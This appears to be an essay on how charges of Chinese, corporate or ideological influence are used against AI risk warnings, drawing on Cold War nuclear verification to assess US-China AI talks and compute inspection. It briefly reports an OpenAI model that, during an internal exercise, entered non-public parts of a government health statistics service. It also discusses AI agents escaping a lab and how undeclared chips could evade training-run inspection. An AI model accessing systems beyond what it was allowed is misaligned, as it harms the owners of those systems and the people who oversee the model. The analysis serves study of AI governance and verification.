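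The published record contradicts Tretyakov. Crutzen and Birks published in 1982, a year before Soviet research on nuclear winter began. Soviet scientists then borrowed American numbers, which would have been odd if the KGB had supplied them. The 1984 analysts had also questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected and knew the capabilities of the people and institutes doing the research. Their government would have gained a great deal from exposing nuclear winter as a Soviet forgery, but they traced the theory to American work on Mars. KGB officers had a reason to take credit for an idea that had frightened the West, so Tretyakov may have sincerely repeated a boast.

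In the mid-1980s, American researchers ran models that included winds and oceans, and found a milder cooling than the one reported in 1983. Some called it "nuclear autumn". In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model to study a war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. In their simulation, the world cooled by 7 to 8 degrees Celsius on average and stayed cold for years, because sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it far above the rain. Stenchikov had once been Aleksandrov's co-author in Moscow, which might worry a suspicious reader, but a 2019 study without him reached much the same result with a different model.

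Scientists still disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere. A group at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would put too little soot there to change the climate much. The group and its critics argue about how cities burn, which doesn't depend on what the KGB wanted in 1983.

US officials also studied nuclear winter on its merits. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified records, found that the Defense Nuclear Agency gave a briefing on "atmospheric trauma" in 1984. A 1988 study by several agencies predicted severe disruption of food production. Even Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". *Nuclear winter*, a paper from the think tank RAND, raised the concern that the political atmosphere might "obstruct sober consideration" of what the theory meant for policy.

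Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid on the night of 31 March 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him. il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions* describes work by the historian Giulia Rispoli and compares how people discredited his findings to later attacks on climate science. The comparison is generous to him, because his public statements were more certain than his calculations justified. Still, critics had reason to reject his results for their errors but not for his nationality.

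Tretyakov's story is still circulating. *The Kremlin's pipe dream*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's public report, presents the KGB's role in starting the debate as established fact. It also warns that Russia planned a new campaign in 2025 to frighten Americans with nuclear winter and weaken support for Ukraine, ideally by recruiting American science communicators. Russia may well have planned this, but an American who explains the current research honestly could now look like a recruit, and readers who believe the Estonian account of the 1980s will think the research was fake from the start.

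### Three charges against AI researchers

People who want to discredit a warning about AI usually accuse the researchers of serving China, serving a company or belonging to an ideology. Accusers often treat these charges as one, but each charge needs different evidence and would damage a warning in a different way.

| Charge | What would support it | What it would mean for the warning |
|---|---|---|
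| Serving China | Payments or instructions from Chinese officials | The researcher might give it whether or not it was true |
| Serving a company | Findings that go easier on that company than on its competitors | Comparisons between companies would be unreliable |
| Belonging to an ideology | Signs that the researcher had reached the conclusion before doing the work | The researcher is sincere, but agreement among members counts for less |

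### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. It began around 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many members later came to believe that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and some joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work on preventing this.

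Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism in mid-September 2026, within days of Amodei's essay. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, talked about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military around. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration's memes as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

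The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the adviser accused the movement of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its concern for animal welfare. A section called "The Anthropic knot" covered Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband, who once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

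Many of these connections are real. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has links to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner also notes that Time found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. The movement's members also differ from the rest of the country. In a 2024 survey, 70% leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32.

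People who think something is dangerous are more likely to study it, so shared beliefs are common among those who do. Accusing them of ideology can weaken their warnings as evidence without showing that the warnings are insincere, as in the case of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned about the pace of AI. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the company and that a network of allies helped to publicise the resignation. If so, Coxon's fear didn't begin with the work at Anthropic, and the resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the company. But Coxon left two months before some of his shares would have vested, and few people give up that much for a belief they don't hold. Goertzel, who also develops AI, accepts that the fear seems heartfelt.

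Other critics cited researchers' beliefs on subjects unrelated to AI, though such beliefs don't change how many tasks a model completes. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, objected that the head of METR, which tests AI models, had supported open borders.

Critics on the left have a nearly opposite complaint. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) writes in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that rich people in Silicon Valley took up the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Both criticisms could be partly true, since several of the movement's biggest donors made their money in technology.

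### Money and Anthropic

The charge of company influence deserves more attention because money can sway researchers without anyone giving an order. Anthropic and its leaders spend openly on politics. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported one such gift by Dario Amodei in July. In September, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, applied the same suspicion to organisations that publish warnings about AI.

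Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, investigated the July letter in which AI company employees asked for the means to slow AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise it. Wang found that Guidelight's Page Hedley had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency businessman later convicted of fraud. But Hedley held that post from 2024 to 2025, after Bankman-Fried's business had collapsed in November 2022.

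Wang also found that Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had donated to a political committee that gets most of its money through a group funded mainly by Anthropic. The donation shows that Adler and Anthropic supported the same cause, but Adler was giving money, not receiving it. The letter's 1,300 signers came from all the leading American AI companies, and Anthropic's competitors would have had little reason to let their staff work for Anthropic's benefit.

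In a post on X, Bass (2026) made a stronger argument about METR, which Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a major funder of AI safety groups. Bass calculated that its Anthropic shares had risen in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months and made up most of its portfolio. If that is right, many safety groups depend on a funder that would lose billions if Anthropic failed, and they should disclose this whenever they assess the company.

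Bass concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll", which is a much bigger claim. A funder's shares give METR a motive to go easy on Anthropic, but only METR's reports could show whether it has. METR has published evaluations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a critic could compare them. Bass also assumed that alarming messages help Anthropic, although strict limits on AI could reduce the value of the shares.

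Some safety researchers oppose Anthropic openly. On 18 November, the day before the company went public, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center titled its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). A group that served Anthropic would be unlikely to have chosen that day. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor, so people could still suspect the center of serving a company's interests.

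### The Sanders panel

The China charge centres on a 75-minute discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), the discussion was about whether uncontrolled AI threatens human existence. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and two Chinese researchers joined online: Xue Lan, who leads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

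Criticism began before anyone had spoken. Responsible Statecraft reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News, which noted that nobody had publicly reported an intelligence breach. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, respected Sanders' concerns but thought Americans shouldn't discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party.

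The accusations grew as others repeated them. Fox News had accurately described Xue as a professor who chairs a committee backed by China's science ministry. In May, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* suggested that Beijing was orchestrating a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. By June, *China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S* (Bond, 2026) was describing the two professors as "senior Chinese officials" whom Sanders had asked to host the event with him.

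Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could sit down together, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported. His argument became stronger a week later, when news came that the two governments were considering putting AI on the agenda of the May summit in Beijing. On 11 May, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* welcomed the talks and asked the leaders to let top scientists agree on limits for dangerous AI behaviour.

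There is no public evidence that Beijing arranged the panel or paid anyone to take part, and the export ban in Sanders' data centre bill is evidence against this. Some of the American alarm about China was paid for. Capelouto cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had hired influencers to present China as a technological threat.

### What Chinese researchers can say

Chinese researchers face the charge of serving China whatever they say, and their links to the state are real. Tsinghua is a public university, and Zeng and Xue both worked on the government committee that wrote China's principles for AI governance. But nearly every senior academic in China depends on public money, so you can't tell a propagandist from a scientist by their state funding. RAND gets more than half its money from the US government, and few people dismiss its research for that reason alone.

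Limits on what Chinese researchers may say are a better reason for caution. In 2020 Tsinghua dismissed Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who had published essays criticising Xi. Colleagues who saw this know the risk of contradicting the leadership in public, so a listener can infer almost nothing about their views from their silence on Chinese censorship or surveillance. They are also less free to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

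In the panel transcript published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and wanted both countries to help poorer ones get access to AI. Both points match official Chinese policy, and Xue would probably have made them whether or not he believed them. He also conceded that China's AI regulatory system had weaknesses, though he did not name any.

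Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from causing catastrophe, and reminded the audience that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed a public statement calling for a halt to its development. The Chinese government has never adopted that position, and leading Chinese companies say they want to build AI as capable as people. Zeng was therefore going beyond what his government required, so his warning is better evidence than Xue's remarks about the race. Neither Zeng nor Xue used the event to ask for an end to American chip controls, the request Beijing would most obviously have wanted.

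*US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, presented the Capitol Hill event as a joint warning and a call for global cooperation. This was good publicity for Tsinghua and for China's image as a responsible power, but it also put a Chinese institution's name to the claim that AI may threaten humanity's existence. Chinese and Western scientists have signed similar warnings together at the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

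### Effects so far

The attacks on effective altruism don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll, published after the attacks began, in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since then. It is unclear whether the attacks increased worry or slowed its growth, because nobody has compared people who saw them with people who didn't. But worry about AI extends far beyond one small, young and mostly left-leaning movement.

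Politicians still invite researchers to brief them. On 16 September, Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to Stan (2026), *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Cotra had worked for years at Open Philanthropy, which made her the kind of expert officials were attacking that week. None of the three works in China, but it is impossible to say whether the reaction in April had anything to do with that. At the April panel, Tegmark had joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", meaning that worry about AI unites people as far apart as Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Axios, 2026, *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*).

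Suspicion has more clearly affected access to the White House. Months before the memo, officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird", one of them told Curi and Caputo. Anthropic has also distanced itself from effective altruism, so the label was already damaging enough that the company wanted to avoid it. There is no sign yet that the attacks have reduced funding for safety research. If Bass's figures are right, the main donors have far more to give than they had in early 2025, which makes it harder to cut off the research's funding but also harder to rebut the company charge.

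The measured effects on Chinese scientists in the United States are more serious. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to find economic spies, and some of the academics it prosecuted were innocent. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and reported in 2023 that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid to do research. People who had suffered were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high. The survey covered all sciences, and nobody has published a similar one for AI safety. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students in "critical fields". Xue and Zeng avoided visa problems because they appeared by video.

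### How researchers defend themselves

Researchers often try to answer suspicion by naming their funders, but this gives critics more material to use against them. Wang's article, for example, draws heavily on public sources such as campaign finance records and the organisations' own lists of donors. Hiding a funder is still much riskier, as the writers around the Congress for Cultural Freedom discovered in 1967. Disclosure also can't remove a conflict of interest. For that, a group needs enough donors to survive losing any one of them, or a rule against assessing companies in which its main donor holds shares.

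Criticising every government is another defence, and European Nuclear Disarmament used it well in the 1980s. It is only moderate evidence of independence, because a clever sponsor will tolerate criticism, as the CIA did. The criticism is more convincing when it hurts the group's own backers. For instance, an AI safety group that takes money from Anthropic's investors proves little by criticising OpenAI. A researcher in Beijing can't safely use this defence, so anyone who demands it from both sides will listen only to Westerners.

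Researchers' best protection against suspicion is to publish their methods and invite others to repeat the work. This eventually settled the claim that the KGB had invented nuclear winter. TTAPS stated its assumptions, so people who disliked its conclusion could change the assumptions and run the calculation again. Some found milder effects, which improved the estimate. Western scientists also asked their Soviet counterparts for independent data on smoke particles and fires but didn't get any. The Soviet "confirmation" failed because it repeated the American calculation with the American numbers.

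Replication is harder in AI than in climate science, because the models that worry researchers most are unreleased. The company that built them decides who can study them, so critics can say it chose friendly evaluators. Evaluators could partly answer this by publishing their test procedures in advance, reporting results that embarrass the company, and asking for a second team chosen by somebody else. A government could choose that team if it hadn't already made up its mind about effective altruists.

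## Talks between rivals and commitments that can be checked

When a government promises a rival that it will limit a dangerous technology, the rival has good reason to doubt it and needs a way to check. The United States and the Soviet Union took about thirty years to work out how to check each other's promises about nuclear tests. Scientists with no authority to negotiate did much of the early work, in meetings that Moscow also used for propaganda.

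### Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences became the best-known example of unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, in which scientists or former officials from rival states meet without speaking for their governments. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for such a meeting in 1955, and the first was held in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. It brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it, but he was an awkward patron because he was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted a Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The organisers soon looked for other money.

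Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the American bomb project for reasons of conscience, organised the conferences until 1973. In a 1998 lecture he said that a few Soviet participants were "obviously sent to push the party line", but that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. He was defending his life's work, so he may have played the problem down. Some people in Congress thought it was worse. A Senate subcommittee published a suspicious analysis of the conferences in 1961, and in 1980 the House intelligence committee heard that Soviet delegates were using them for propaganda.

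Both accounts can be true. A delegate could follow instructions to make speeches about American aggression, but instructions were little help in discussing how far seismic waves travel. The participants also kept reporters out, so nobody had to win an argument in public. The Soviet scientists' closeness to their government made them suspect, but it was also a reason to talk to them, because they could repeat at home what they had heard. At a conference in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues found this strange, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Pugwash was not the only reason for the treaty, since the defences were also expensive and didn't work very well.

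Pugwash's part in the 1963 test ban is easier to trace. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, but a small underground explosion looked much like one of the many minor earthquakes that happen every year. Washington therefore wanted to send inspectors, whom Moscow regarded as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed using sealed, unstaffed seismographs, known as black boxes, so that no foreigner would need to live near them.

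That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The Americans had asked for eight to ten inspections and came down to seven. Neither side would go further, so in July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and agreed within two weeks to ban all others. The treaty included no black boxes. The proposal had given Khrushchev a way to accept instruments and inspectors again after his government withdrew its earlier offers in 1961, but the two sides agreed only to limits that each could check without the other's help.

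### When cheating pays

A government considering breaking a promise can weigh what it would gain against the risk of getting caught. If p is the chance of getting caught, G the gain from cheating unnoticed and L the loss from exposure, cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L. For example, if exposure would hurt four times as much as successful cheating would help, cheating is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in five.

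Instruments and inspectors raise p, while treaties and public promises raise L. Accepting them is therefore a costly signal, and stricter checks make the signal stronger. The Soviet Union accepted several kinds of check in the 1980s, each of which made it harder to lie.

### From a moratorium to a joint experiment

In the summer of 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, with good reason. The Soviet Union had just hurried through a series of tests, as it had before announcing a similar halt in 1958, and Gorbachev had obviously chosen the date for its effect on the public.

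But foreign seismographs would have recorded any sizeable Soviet test, so Gorbachev could not have lied about stopping. He also kept extending the moratorium, and the Soviet Union went nearly nineteen months without a test before resuming in February 1987. The United States carried out more than twenty tests in that time. A government that only wanted headlines could easily have stopped testing for five months, but nineteen months was a real sacrifice for the Soviet military, which complained about it.

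The remaining doubt was about small tests, which foreign instruments might miss. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismographs near the two countries' test sites. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the American side. His main partner, Evgeny Velikhov, was a vice president of the academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, so the Soviet side was unofficial mostly in name. In July American seismologists set up a station at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, and two more stations followed.

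With no nuclear tests under way, the seismologists recorded earthquakes and later chemical explosions. They found that the old, hard rock of Kazakhstan carried signals so well that small explosions would be easier to detect than sceptics had assumed. The stations also weakened the common American argument that Moscow would never let foreigners bring such instruments into the country. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests.

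The rock also mattered to a dispute about whether Moscow was already cheating. A 1974 treaty, which neither side had ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from its magnitude, and they have published a formula for each site, in which Y is the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Soviet site: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

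A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons therefore had a magnitude of about 6.1. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give about 470 kilotons, three times the limit, because the hotter ground under Nevada absorbs more of the signal. American officials corrected for part of the difference, but the Reagan administration still accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. They had looked like violations because nobody had measured a Soviet explosion of known size.

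The two governments made that measurement in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans put a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Both sides also recorded the explosions on seismographs, so they could match a known yield to its seismic signal. In 1990 they signed new rules for checking the 1974 treaty and ratified it.

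### Inspectors at the missile factory

The 1987 missile treaty, which grew out of Reagan's zero option, went further than monitoring by seismograph because it let each side inspect the other's missile sites. Each government had to declare how many of the banned missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors from the other side counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could return to declared sites at short notice for thirteen years. American inspectors also lived outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, and Soviet inspectors did the same kind of monitoring at a plant in Utah.

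The declarations did as much as the visits to make lying difficult. Before the treaty, an American photograph of a Soviet missile in a forest showed only where that missile was. Afterwards, a single banned missile outside a declared site was a violation, whatever Moscow intended. A government that wanted to hide some missiles also had to hide their launchers, crews and repair records, and keep its false totals consistent across years of visits.

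The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Russia displayed the missile's canister in 2019, but the United States said this proved nothing about the missile's range and left the treaty that August. The accusation may well have been right, but with no routine way to check it, other countries had to decide whether to believe American intelligence or Russian denials.

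### Talking about AI before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement and announced no date for another meeting.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the sentence, so neither can easily deny it. Neither had to change much, because American policy already required a human decision and there was no sign that China planned to give the decision to a machine. The agreement also included no way to check compliance. A foreign inspector would have to see how a government's nuclear command system works, and a nuclear power is very unlikely to show that to a rival.

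Unofficial talks went further. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, has spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security, which he discussed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and China's Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Six months later, a Chinese standards committee put self-copying AI on its official list of risks. The scientists may have influenced the committee, or both may have read the same research.

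The Chinese participants, like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, are useful partly because of their ties to the state, and they work under similar restrictions. So far the dialogues have produced lists of things that governments should do, but nothing like the black box, a device that both governments could discuss and that narrowed a disagreement.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is closer to a shared account of the facts. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, about a hundred experts write it, and it makes no policy recommendations. Thirty countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, named advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. So did the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China also backed the second edition in February 2026, but the United States withheld its support, according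 to Time. Backing the report makes it harder for a government to call a danger imaginary later. That may be one reason the Trump administration withheld its support, after a year of mocking talk of AI safety.

### One agreement, two announcements

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials welcomed the talks partly because Washington would learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible reason to attend, even for a government with no interest in safety. The first exchange took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

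Days after the dispute over Amodei's essay, the leaders met in Washington and made the arrangement formal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both governments' announcements, which differ in small but revealing ways.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
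| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Neither China's announcement nor the English report from Xinhua, the state news agency, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used the term. The difference hardly matters as long as both sides mean all AI, but it would matter if a Chinese or American official could later say that "SI" covers only vastly more powerful systems that are still far off. The White House's claim also shows how quickly a government will describe its own preference to its own audience as a joint decision.

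The governments also disagreed about the dialogue's purpose. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Two days after the announcement, China's foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Each government was reassuring a different audience, and neither remark rules out talks about accidents.

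Neither government said what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel, thought later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups.

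OpenAI has said that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The case shows how hard it is to decide which incidents Washington should report to Beijing. A broad rule would mean reporting every embarrassing incident of this kind to a rival, while a narrow one might leave out the early signs of something worse.

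### Did the November round take place?

By 5 December neither government had announced that the round had taken place. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the meeting would be, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to another department, according to Beijing Daily. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no separate date for the round. On 24 November Abiri, the law professor who wrote about deregulation, still described the round as due that month when he discussed its agenda in the Chinese magazine Caixin.

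The two governments may count something else as the round. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, and that the United States expected to exchange methods there for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November. Officials may also have met privately, though governments usually announce a meeting they had promised to hold.

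Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control but mentions no military agreement.

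Bessent's version could be true, since Chinese summaries of such meetings leave out a lot. But Beijing hasn't publicly promised what he described, so nobody could accuse it of breaking the promise. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

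### Which promises would cost a liar anything?

As costly signals, the existing commitments on AI are mostly weak.

| Commitment | What it costs a government that doesn't mean it | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Nothing, unless it wanted to automate the decision | Probably nobody before a war |
| The AI dialogue, 2026 | Some officials' time | Anybody, if no meeting takes place |
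| The incident channel, 2026 | Nothing until something goes wrong, then an embarrassing admission | The other government, if it hears of the incident another way |
| Humans in major military operations, 2026, as Bessent described it | Nothing, since nobody has defined "major" | Probably nobody |
| Backing the International AI Safety Report | A little freedom to deny the dangers | Anybody who reads the list of backers |

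The incident channel could become the most valuable of these, because neither country gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for the same reason, and it was useful even though it was not evidence of either side's good faith. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an incident happens. Their argument is supported by what happened in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

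But even with the line open, a message alone may not be enough. Suppose Chinese AI agents break into an American power company and Beijing says they escaped from a laboratory. It would probably say the same if it had ordered the attack. To be convincing, it would have to include something an attacker wouldn't want to give away, such as the agents' logs or the means of shutting them down. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, similarly argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding to it, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

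The most specific proposal for fixing this came from the Chinese side. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the Chinese state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue"). It proposed that the two governments agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. It also called for wider international participation, a familiar Chinese position. The account does not officially speak for anyone, but a penalty for failing to report would bind China as much as the United States, which makes the proposal more serious than most. Neither government has announced such a rule.

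### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI development would need something to measure, as explosions were measured under the test ban. Chips are the obvious choice, because a large training run needs many of them. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training such a model in 90 days takes about 26,000 chips. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 36 megawatts, about as much as a small town. A satellite can photograph a building that houses them, and the local electricity company can detect its power use.

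Knowing where a data center is doesn't show what its chips are used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, and that developers should keep a record of each run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips rather than all of them, then repeat short stretches of the recorded training to see whether it produces the saved copies. If a company used 2% of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.

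Sampling can't account for chips that inspectors don't know about, so it depends on complete declarations, as the missile treaty did. Smuggled chips and chips that a company rents abroad could go undeclared. At the Shenzhen summit, neither side showed any sign of wanting to disclose its chips. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on Chinese use of American chips, including in overseas data centres. It may have had good reasons, but a Chinese developer that expects sanctions for using a chip has little reason to declare it.

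Distrust of the monitoring equipment is another obstacle. China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of hiding "backdoors" in its chips, so Beijing would hardly trust an American chip that sent out information about its owner. Soviet and American scientists dealt with similar suspicion by examining instruments together, and inspectors at Votkinsk could measure a missile's size without learning much about how it worked. An AI equivalent would be a device that engineers from both countries designed together, which would record the amount of computing but nothing about the model. Several research groups have proposed such devices, but none is ready for use between countries that expect each other to tamper with it.

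Measuring computing power may also fail to identify advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that better methods had improved them more than additional chips had. Inspectors who looked only for training runs above Biden's threshold would have missed these models, much as the seismographs of the 1950s might have missed a small bomb in a large cavern.

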